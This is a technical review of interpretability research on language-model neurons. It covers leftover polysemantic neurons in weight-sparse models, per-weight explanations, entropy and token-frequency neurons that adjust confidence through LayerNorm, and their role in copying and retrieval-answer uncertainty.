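They suggest two explanations. A small amount of superposition might be useful however large the model is, or the models might be too narrow to give every concept its own unit. Their training method suggests a third explanation, that some of the polysemantic neurons may be unused by-products of training. To reduce the number of dead neurons, they kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron. They suspect that this keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which would make randomly chosen units look less monosemantic.

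A different kind of neuron appears in the circuit for closing brackets in Python lists, where the model must output either one closing bracket or two. Earlier layers detect the opening brackets, estimate the nesting depth and write the result to one coordinate of the residual stream. The circuit also uses 48 final-layer MLP neurons, which the researchers left out of their main description.

Deleting that layer makes the model worse at the task, but the researchers could delete it safely if they strengthened the coordinate that carries the answer, which has the same effect as scaling and shifting the logits. Replacing the part of the layer that the circuit used with a linear function also worked fairly well. Across ordinary training text, this replacement raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 when they set the same outputs to zero, so the linear function preserved about 78% of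 that part's benefit.

The combined effect of these neurons is nearly linear, as it was for the leftover neurons of the toy network. But here it changes a language model's confidence, because when there are two possible answers, a stronger signal makes the probabilities more concentrated. Gao and colleagues treat the neurons as harmless redundancy but warn that rescaling a circuit in this way can hide superposition. They do not report what each of the 48 neurons responds to, so we do not know whether the neurons are polysemantic.

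The researchers also added a dense table that adjusts the logits based only on the most recent token, so the neurons would not have to learn which tokens commonly follow each other. The table improved the loss, but nobody has reported whether removing it from a weight-sparse model produces more polysemantic neurons.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a neuron with few connections through its individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions describing those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", and the researchers kept the best one.

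A good description covers the places where the weight matters and no others. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the description does not apply lowers the loss to 2.3408, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected any description that applied to more than half of all tokens.

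They then tested the descriptions on new text. The strictest test required a weight's average score to pass reliably across ten separate samples. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
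| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because they have the same architecture. The absolute numbers are less certain. On a simpler test, rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable explanation, but they aren't necessarily polysemantic. The score for one weight in the quotation-mark circuit rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when its description could refer to the previous eight tokens as well as the current one. Other weights might need descriptions of meaning or grammar that a short Python function cannot express.

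A neuron with several kinds of weights isn't necessarily polysemantic. In Drori's sparse model, the researchers examined the 20 most influential input weights of a neuron that responds to verbs of speech. Six increase its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", while three reduce it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Others respond to punctuation, modal verbs or particular phrases. The weights for "thought" and "believed" may help keep the neuron specific to speech, so counting each group as a separate meaning would overstate how many features the neuron represents.

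### The chance of missing a small group

Sampling neurons can show that most of a network is clean, but it can easily fail to reveal a small leftover group. In the feature decoder, the leftover neurons made up 6% of the layer. If the Sparse Transformer contained the same proportion, a random sample of 20 neurons would miss all of them about 27% of the time. The larger sample of 100 would contain about six, but even if all six scored no better than chance, the average would fall by only about 0.02, which is less than the uncertainty in the reported score.

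A smaller group would be even harder to find. If eight neurons in each layer of the Sparse Transformer had a general function, a random sample of 100 neurons would include none of them about 91% of the time.

The scoring methods also handle general-purpose neurons poorly. The test for the Sparse Transformer needs examples on which a neuron is inactive, so it can't score a neuron that is always active. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject descriptions that apply to more than half of all tokens. This rule excludes vague descriptions, but a weight that mattered on every token could not pass either, even with the accurate description "always". A weight with a simple general function can therefore count as uninterpretable.

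A search for the remaining polysemantic neurons should therefore cover every neuron and record how often each is active and what changes when it is deleted. Korznikov et al. and Gao et al. released their models, so other researchers could do this without training new ones. But both sets of models are small and were trained on narrow kinds of text, so the results might not carry over to ordinary language models.

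## Entropy neurons, which change a language model's confidence but not its choice

Ordinary language models, which are not trained to have interpretable neurons, contain a few final-layer neurons with a general function. These entropy neurons change the model's confidence but usually not which token is most likely. Researchers found them by examining the neurons' weights rather than the text that activates them. Entropy neurons change the number that the final LayerNorm divides by, so an analysis that treats this number as fixed would make them appear to do almost nothing.

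### Large weights with little direct effect

Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed these neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. A final-layer neuron can affect the prediction only through the last LayerNorm and the unembedding. The neurons they found had large output weights, yet multiplying those weights by the unembedding gave almost no change in the logits. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov speculated that the neurons add a constant to the residual stream and act as regularisers.

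Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) independently found and named the same kind of neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They were examining the neurons with the largest weights in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. Because training included weight decay, a neuron that still has large weights at the end is probably useful. Most of these neurons fired on the marker at the start of a text. The neuron with the 15th-largest weights had the most uniform direct effect on the logits of any of the model's 98,304 neurons. It therefore had practically no direct effect on the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

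The measure behind this observation is the variance of a neuron's effect across the vocabulary. In the normalised form that Stolfo and colleagues use, it is

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖) ].

Here w is the vector of the neuron's output weights, and u_t is the row of the unembedding that produces the logit of token t. Each term is the cosine similarity between the two, so the size of the neuron's weights doesn't affect the variance. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with half of the tokens and −0.3 with the other half. The variance is 0.09, and the neuron moves probability from one half of the vocabulary to the other. If all its cosines are 0.01, the variance is zero and the neuron's direct effect cancels in the softmax.

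Gurnee and colleagues guessed that the neuron works like temperature, the number people often divide a model's logits by to make generated text more or less predictable. To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of increasing values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the entropy neuron's activation greatly increased LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy of the prediction, but left the rank of the correct next token mostly unchanged. The loss fell where the model had been overconfident and rose where it had been underconfident.

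Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, but it may never do this on ordinary text. They also saw cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

### How a larger divisor flattens the prediction

In the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues worked out, an entropy neuron writes into directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps almost to zero, which they call its effective null space. This makes the residual stream vector longer with almost no direct effect on the logits. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the part that determines the logits, so all the logits shrink too.

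Suppose that with nothing in the null space, the readable part gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are then 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy is about 0.44 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The readable part, of length r, is at right angles to the null-space part, of length n, so LayerNorm's divisor is proportional to √(r² + n²). The table shows what happens as n grows.

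| Null-space length, relative to the readable part | Logits | Probability of the top token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 84% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 77% | 0.66 |
| 1.73 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.83 |

The same token has the highest logit in every row. To halve the logits, the null-space part has to be 1.73 times as long as the part that the unembedding reads. If it were only a tenth as long, it would shrink the logits by only half a per cent. So to change the logits much, a neuron of this kind would need large output weights, a large activation, or other neurons that write in the same direction.

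The calculation may also explain why a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy, although Gurnee and colleagues do not make this argument. The stream may already have a component in the null space when the neuron writes to it. Suppose the readable part has a length of 10 and the stream already contains −6 in the neuron's direction, for a total length of √(100 + 36) = 11.7. If the neuron adds 6, it cancels the −6 and the length falls to 10, so the logits grow by 17%. If the neuron adds more than 6, the length starts to rise again, and it exceeds its starting value once the neuron adds more than 12. The same neuron can therefore make the model more confident at a moderate activation and less confident at a high one.

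Gurnee and colleagues found a second neuron that is consistent with this explanation. It is in the second-to-last layer of the same model and has large weights. Its output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to the first neuron's, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation lowered LayerNorm's divisor and made the predictions more concentrated. They found an even clearer pair in GPT-2 Small and suggested that the model keeps one or more directions for its overall uncertainty, which neurons can raise or lower.

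The scaling is not perfectly uniform in GPT-2, because LayerNorm's learned shift adds a fixed amount to each logit that a larger divisor does not reduce. Suppose two tokens get 4 and 3.8 from the residual stream and 0 and 0.15 from the shift, so their logits are 4 and 3.95. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 2.05, and the second token now ranks higher. Only nearly tied tokens can switch order this way. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, has no such shift, but a neuron can still reorder nearly tied tokens if its output weights lie partly outside the null space.

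### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

An effective null space is surprising in a trained model. GPT-2 Small's unembedding has far more outputs than inputs, so its dimensions don't require it to ignore any input direction. The model also can't use the directions it ignores to tell tokens apart.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for ignored directions by computing the unembedding's singular values, one for each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. They then compared the output weights of six entropy neurons with each direction and found that all six write almost exclusively to the last few directions.

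To make the comparison meaningful, Stolfo and colleagues first subtract the average over all tokens from the unembedding, so that a direction that raises every logit equally counts as ignored. They also remove the part of each neuron's weights that adds the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream, because LayerNorm would subtract that part anyway.

To score every neuron in the layer, they measured how much of its output lies in the null space:

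ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖,

where the columns of V₀ are the 12 directions with the smallest singular values. A neuron that writes only to the null space has a ρ of 1. Twelve of 768 directions would contain 1.6% of the squared length of a random vector, so a neuron with no preference would have a ρ of about √0.016, or 0.125.

The researchers do not know for certain why training produces these directions, but dropout seems to encourage them. They compared two versions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The version with dropout had smaller singular values overall, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. Dropout encourages redundant storage of information, which might leave some combinations of coordinates carrying no extra information. The comparison does not rule out entropy neurons in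 models trained without dropout.

### Freezing the divisor

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much an entropy neuron matters on real text, which weights alone cannot show. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation, ran GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text, and recorded the average absolute change in the loss, which they call the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation but kept LayerNorm's divisor at its value from before the ablation, which leaves only the direct effect. The difference between the two effects comes from the change in the divisor.

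Suppose an entropy neuron is unusually active and has flattened the logits from 4, 2, 0 to 2, 1, 0. If setting the neuron to its average restores the original logits, and the top token is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14. If the divisor is frozen when the neuron is set to its average, the logits stay at 2, 1, 0 and the loss does not change, so the neuron's direct effect is zero. An ordinary neuron might instead have contributed 0.5 of the first logit's 2. Removing that contribution raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.60, and by almost the same amount when the divisor is frozen.

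The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Across the final layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through LayerNorm. This agreement is strong evidence for the mechanism because ρ is calculated from the weights alone, while the ablation measures the model's behaviour.

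The result is also evidence that these neurons do more than add a constant, because setting a neuron's activation to its average would leave a constant contribution unchanged.

An average of absolute changes in loss does not show whether a neuron improves the predictions. A neuron that lowered the loss on half of the tokens and raised it by the same amount on the other half would score the same as one that lowered it by that amount on every token.

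### Other models and other ways to choose the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, they ablated final-layer neurons across 4,000 tokens and compared the change in entropy with how often the most likely token changed. A distinct group of neurons had a large effect on entropy but little effect on which token was most likely. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on LayerNorm's subtraction of the average.

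Entropy neurons act through the divisor more in some models than in others. One measure of this is one minus the ratio of the direct effect, which is the change in loss with the divisor frozen, to the total effect. It is about 0.8 for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 0.3 to 0.4 in Pythia and Gemma. The effects through the divisor and directly through the logits can partly cancel, in which case freezing the divisor can make the change in loss larger and the measure negative, so these numbers are not percentages of the neuron's effect. The lower values still mean that entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma also act substantially through ordinary changes to the logits. Differences in architecture or training may explain this, but nobody has isolated the cause.

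Large output weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in five models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low logit variance and a high ρ had smaller output weights than the other neurons in the layer, so the researchers dropped weight size as a criterion. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by its output weights to the residual stream, so small weights could still have a large effect if the activations are large. The researchers did not check whether this happens.

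| Study | How it chose the neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | large weights, low logit variance | GPT-2 Small and Medium |
| Stolfo and colleagues | large weights, low logit variance; then ρ and the effect through LayerNorm | GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B |
| Tighidet and colleagues | low logit variance, high ρ | GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B |

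None of these criteria has a natural cut-off, so the number of entropy neurons counted in a model depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose. Counts of six in one model and 12 in another therefore don't show whether larger models have more of them. Tighidet and colleagues picked as few as they could, which gave the 12 in Phi-1.5. They put the share of the layer at under 0.2% in one place and at 1.5% in another. The smaller figure is correct, since 12 of the layer's 8,192 neurons is 0.15%.

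### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working in a model that always divides by the same number. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average and trained the model a little further after each replacement, because replacing all of them at once ruined the model. They replaced the final LayerNorm last, and during training they penalized large differences between tokens in the size of the residual stream.

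The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered collection of varied text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the loss of the best comparison model of the same size. At each size, one comparison model kept its LayerNorms and had the same amount of further training, which helps separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of training. The title of the paper's conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to small models.

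Baroni and colleagues then ranked the final-layer neurons by the size of their output weights divided by their logit variance. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the comparison model and the model without LayerNorm. Setting each one to its average activation changed the original model's loss, changed the comparison model's loss less, and didn't change the loss of the model without LayerNorm. Ablating all three together lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% but changed its loss by only about 0.1%, and it changed neither measure in the model without LayerNorm.

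Part of this result follows from arithmetic. With a fixed divisor, nothing written to the unembedding's null space can change the logits, so a final-layer neuron that writes only there cannot affect the prediction. The experiment also showed that the neurons kept writing there, although further training could have shifted their output towards directions that affect the logits. That training lasted only 500 steps for GPT-2 Medium, so we don't know whether a model trained from the beginning without LayerNorm would regulate its confidence with other neurons.

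The neurons are also sensitive to training. The comparison model kept its LayerNorms, but ablating the three neurons had a much weaker effect than in the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to their training settings and note that the effective null space had become slightly smaller.

### What happened to calibration

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A model can have lower entropy without being overconfident, so Baroni and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives its first choice a probability of 80% on a set of tokens and is right on 77% of them, the gap for that set is 0.03.

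The paper gives the original GPT-2 Medium's calibration error as 0.0019, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The intended figure is almost certainly 0.019, because 0.0019 is far outside that interval and 0.019 is close to the 0.022 reported for GPT-2 XL. Without LayerNorm, the error was 0.034, which is about 1.8 times the corrected figure, not 18 times as the misprint would suggest.

Losing the entropy neurons explains only some of this. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by a little over 3%, whereas the model without LayerNorm had 12% less entropy than the original. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three in the comparison model lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP layers throughout the model handle uncertainty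 less well when the size of their inputs varies.

The largest model complicates the story further:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Comparison model | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here the model without LayerNorm was less confident than the comparison model but also less well calibrated, so the further training was enough to explain the fall in entropy. For GPT-2 Medium, the reported calibration figures compare the model without LayerNorm only with the original, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from training.

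Baroni and colleagues also describe GPT-2 XL as an exception because ablating its top three neurons increased confidence instead of decreasing it. This conflicts with their result for GPT-2 Medium, where ablation lowered entropy and so also increased confidence. One of the two descriptions is probably reversed, so for now the exception isn't evidence for or against the mechanism.

Estimates of what one part of a model contributes to the logits can be misleading because researchers often treat the divisor as fixed when making them. Using the same models, Baroni and colleagues found that estimates made this way for the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

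### Whether these are leftover polysemantic neurons

Like the toy network's leftover neurons, entropy neurons have a general effect, but each study selected them by their weights rather than by setting aside a language model's clean neurons and examining the rest. GPT-2 is also not mostly monosemantic, so its entropy neurons are not leftover neurons in the strict sense, even if they respond to several unrelated features.

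There is little evidence about what activates entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found that, on text that repeats itself, entropy neurons change their activation more than almost any other final-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. Repetition is only one condition, and an abstract one, since any text can repeat. No one appears to have collected an entropy neuron's strongest activations across a large body of ordinary text and counted the features that triggered them, as Gurnee and others did for the French neurons in Pythia.

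Such a count could be hard to interpret, because an entropy neuron that responds to one feature could look polysemantic. For example, a neuron might fire on a half-finished surname, in a repeated list and after an unusual abbreviation because in all three cases the model is about to make a confident guess that often turns out wrong. That risk is a single feature, but it is a property of the model's own prediction and is difficult to recognise from the text alone. Someone reading the passages would call the neuron polysemantic, and automatic scoring methods that show a language model only the activating passages would probably miss the feature too.

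The effect on the output is much easier to describe. Gurnee and colleagues compare entropy neurons to motor neurons and group them with components that are better understood as carrying out an action than as representing a feature. An entropy neuron does the same thing in every context that activates it, but it could still meet even the stricter definition of polysemanticity from the survey by Barez and others, because intervening on it would change the model's confidence in all of those contexts.

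The weights rule out the explanation that an entropy neuron responds to many things because it stores several features for later use. Only LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the final layer, and the unembedding is almost insensitive to the neuron's output. Whatever activates the neuron, it therefore affects the prediction mainly by changing LayerNorm's divisor. The argument is strongest for GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It is weaker for Pythia and Gemma, where more of the effect bypasses the divisor, and it does not cover neurons in earlier layers, such as the one that raises confidence in GPT-2 Medium, because later layers can use their output. Ablating entropy neurons does change the probabilities and, in a small share of the prompts that Tighidet and colleagues tested, the answer.

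It is unknown whether a language model with mostly clean neurons would still have entropy neurons. Anyone could look for them in the released Sparse Transformer and weight-sparse models by computing logit variance and ρ, provided that the model normalises its residual stream before the unembedding. Both measures depend only on the weights, so they can cover every neuron in the final layer, including always-active neurons, on which the scoring methods for the Sparse Transformer fail. If a few neurons stood out, recording what activates them would show whether they are also the ones that stay polysemantic.

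## When language models use their confidence neurons

An entropy neuron's weights show how it can change a prediction through the final LayerNorm's divisor, but not when it does so. Researchers have studied when these neurons act using repeated text, prompts that contradict what a model has memorised, and questions paired with retrieved documents. In each case, some entropy neurons lower the model's confidence while it copies from earlier text, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

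### Repeated text

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. When a token A reappears, they attend to the token B that followed it earlier and raise the probability that B comes next.

Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages of web text and added a second copy after each one. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100 of these sequences (an appendix gives the number as 500) and recorded the activations of its six entropy neurons. In the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and four of the six neurons changed their activation substantially.

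The researchers then clipped each neuron, lowering its activation in the second copy to its average from the first copy whenever it rose above that average. Clipping neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer) cut the output's entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so those two neurons make the model a little more confident on repeated text.

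The 70% is relative to an entropy that is already low, and ordinary text rarely repeats 100 tokens exactly. In 1,000 natural passages that repeated a six-token phrase, clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by at most 20%.

Neuron 11.2870 fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat, then becomes less active. Early in a repeat, there is little evidence that it will continue. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may come before a different name.

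### A signal that text is repeating

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads activate these neurons by forcing heads to attend only to the first token of the sequence, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy. Disabling the strongest induction head this way reduced neuron 11.2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the next two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

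In another test, they replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes the information about which token to copy but keeps the head's average contribution during a repeat. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so it seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. Passages that activate it may therefore share no words or subject, even though one internal signal explains much of its activity.

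Adding the signal during the first copy barely affected the neurons, so the signal is not enough by itself. Stolfo and colleagues did not trace the whole circuit, but they suggest that later layers combine the signal with a second sign of repetition, such as the output of heads that detect duplicate tokens.

### The value of hedging

In the duplicated passages, the copied token is always correct, so making the model less confident in it can only raise the loss. In ordinary text, repeats break off and confident predictions are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and an entropy neuron halves their logits:

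| | Logits of 4 and 0 | Logits of 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Loss if the second token is correct | 4.02 | 2.13 |

Halving the logits raises the loss by 0.11 when the first token is correct and lowers it by 1.89 when it is not. It therefore lowers the average loss if the first token is wrong more than about 5.4% of the time. The original logits imply a 1.8% chance of that, so halving them helps only if the model is substantially overconfident.

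Stolfo and colleagues clipped neuron 11.2378 on ordinary web text and found that the neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented much larger losses on confident errors. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss when a different token followed. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had similar effects.

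But anything that flattens predictions will help with confident errors and hurt correct predictions. Better evidence of calibration would be that the neuron is more active before confident errors than before equally confident correct predictions.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by relying more on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues counted the tokens in Pythia 410M's public training text and found that the model's less confident predictions tended to be closer to these overall frequencies. They then looked for token frequency neurons, which are final-layer neurons that move predictions towards or away from these frequencies.

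They represent the frequencies as a direction in the space of logits, with one entry for each token t:

v_t = log p_t − average of log p over all tokens.

Here p_t is the token's share of the training text. The entries of v are positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so adding a positive multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely relative to rare ones.

To isolate a neuron's effect along this direction, the researchers set the neuron to its average activation, which changes the logits from l to l′. They then restored the original amount of v:

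l̃ = l′ + [((l − l′) · v) / ‖v‖²] v.

If the neuron affects the logits only along v, the correction restores them completely and the loss returns to its original value. The correction does nothing if the neuron's effect is perpendicular to v. The test works like freezing LayerNorm's divisor, but it holds the frequency component constant instead.

For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, the correction removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. But in GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did.

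Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves predictions towards the token frequencies and lowers confidence. Its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that this works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequencies justify. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model gives them probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%. Suppressing the most common token and promoting the rarest can bring the prediction back to 60%, 30% and 10%, which raises the entropy from 0.59 to 0.90.

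On duplicated passages, the same neuron raises the model's confidence instead of lowering it. It becomes more active there, and clipping it raises the entropy. The neuron also lowers the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well and raises it on tokens that the model predicts badly. This may be because the copied token is often rarer than its competitors, so suppressing common tokens increases its lead. A token frequency neuron can therefore raise or lower confidence depending on which token the model already favours.

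### Token frequencies in the unembedding

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that a model stores token frequencies in its unembedding, and that token frequency neurons are only one way of using them. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a single direction in the residual stream, d, that the unembedding converts into approximately the overall token frequencies. They split the model's final vector into λd and a part perpendicular to d, which gives

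probability of a token ∝ (its frequency)^λ × (a factor from the context).

Token frequencies get full weight when λ is 1, are ignored when it is 0, and count against common tokens when it is negative. In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it rose again when they switched to a different article partway through. Late in a passage, λ averaged 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B, but was slightly negative in the 70B model.

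In this account, any attention head or neuron that writes along d changes how much the model relies on token frequencies. This fits the small role of token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small. Liu and colleagues say that pushing the final vector further along d moves the prediction towards the token frequencies, and they confirmed this in Llama 3.2 3B. Neuron 23.417 is harder to explain because it pushes against common tokens and still moves the prediction towards the frequencies.

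Both results could be correct. If the context factor also favours common tokens, the prediction can give them more probability than their frequencies would, and pushing against d then brings the prediction closer to those frequencies. Measuring λ in Pythia 410M with and without the neuron would help settle this.

Changing λ can also change a model's answers. Reducing it by 35% at every token raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's accuracy on school maths problems from 87.7% to 89.4%, whereas similar changes along a random direction did not help. Liu and colleagues tried changing λ in nine models and chose the best setting for each after seeing the results, but only two models improved significantly.

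### Prompts that contradict the model's memory

If entropy neurons suppress copying, ablating them should make a model copy more. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give another answer. For each fact, the researchers chose false answers to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it could not have learned them in training.

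The researchers set all the entropy neurons they had selected in a model, such as the 12 in Phi-1.5, to their average activations at the same time. They compared the results with those for 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. The table gives the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed | Other answers that became copies | Memorised answers that became copies |
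|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

In every model except Mistral-7B, ablating the entropy neurons turned more of the "other" answers into copies than random ablations did. This supports the idea that entropy neurons suppress copying. The evidence that they favour memorised knowledge is weaker, because Mistral-7B was the only model in which ablating them turned memorised answers into copies clearly more often than random ablations did.

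The effects are also small, with at most 1% of all answers changing. In Mistral-7B and Pythia, between 7% and 9% of the random sets changed at least as many answers. Fixing the neurons at three standard deviations above their average changed 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers, but an effect at such extreme values is weak evidence of what the neurons normally do.

Small effects are expected from this mechanism because the models always gave the most likely token, and entropy neurons seldom change which token that is unless two are nearly tied. The experiment therefore mostly measures a side effect of entropy neurons. Recording how much probability the copied answer gains or loses would be a more sensitive test.

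### Answers from retrieved documents

Users sometimes want a model to copy, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Developers can use the entropy of the output to flag answers that the documents may not support. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTRYGUE* that this works poorly because induction heads lower entropy by supporting the copied answer but also raise it by activating entropy neurons.

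The researchers tested this on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, using correct answers on which the induction heads were especially active. Replacing the output of five induction heads with its average raised loss and entropy more than replacing that of five random heads. Replacing the induction heads' output also reduced the activations of the entropy neurons in the three models tested. Separately, ablating the 30 neurons with the lowest logit variance raised entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect on it. The researchers selected the neurons by logit variance alone, so some might not act mainly through the normalisation step.

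Their method, INTRYGUE, adjusts the entropy according to how active the induction heads are:

score = SinkRate × entropy.

The SinkRate is high when an induction head's attention stays on one token, often a punctuation mark, instead of moving along the text it copies. If two answers both have an entropy of 2 but SinkRates of 0.3 and 0.8, their scores are 0.6 and 1.6, and the second is more suspect. For long answers, the method works best with the lowest SinkRate among the heads and the highest entropy among the tokens, while averages work better for short answers.

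Kuleshova and colleagues evaluated six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters on CoQA and on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. They also evaluated three of the models on questions from MS MARCO and longer news summaries from CNN/DM. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one (0.5 for guessing).

INTRYGUE matched or beat the best of 15 other methods in most cases. Its largest gain was for Mistral-7B on CNN/DM, where it scored 0.69 and the next-best method scored 0.64. But for Llama-2-13B on MS MARCO, a classifier trained on attention patterns beat it, 0.76 to 0.73. On CoQA, INTRYGUE's advantage over plain average entropy was only about 0.01 across the six models, less than the variation between runs.

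These gains are weak evidence for the entropy-neuron explanation, because the score does not use those neurons. The SinkRate alone distinguishes supported from unsupported answers, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four tests, so multiplying by it could help even if entropy neurons had no effect. Disabling induction heads also raises entropy, so their overall effect is to lower it. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether plain entropy then identifies unsupported answers more accurately.

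### One calibration system or several mechanisms

Entropy neurons occur in several model families, and in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B they lower the model's confidence on both ordinary and repeated text. This suggests that the mechanism is widespread, but not that a central system sets a model's confidence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that some attention heads in GPT-2 also raise the entropy of the output, though most lower it. Stolfo and colleagues likewise expect models to have other components that regulate confidence.

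Further training can change a model's confidence without changing its entropy neurons much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten strongest candidate entropy neurons in base models with the ten strongest in versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. The two groups overlapped heavily and had similar weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because neurons with the same output weights can have different effects if further training changes when they are active.

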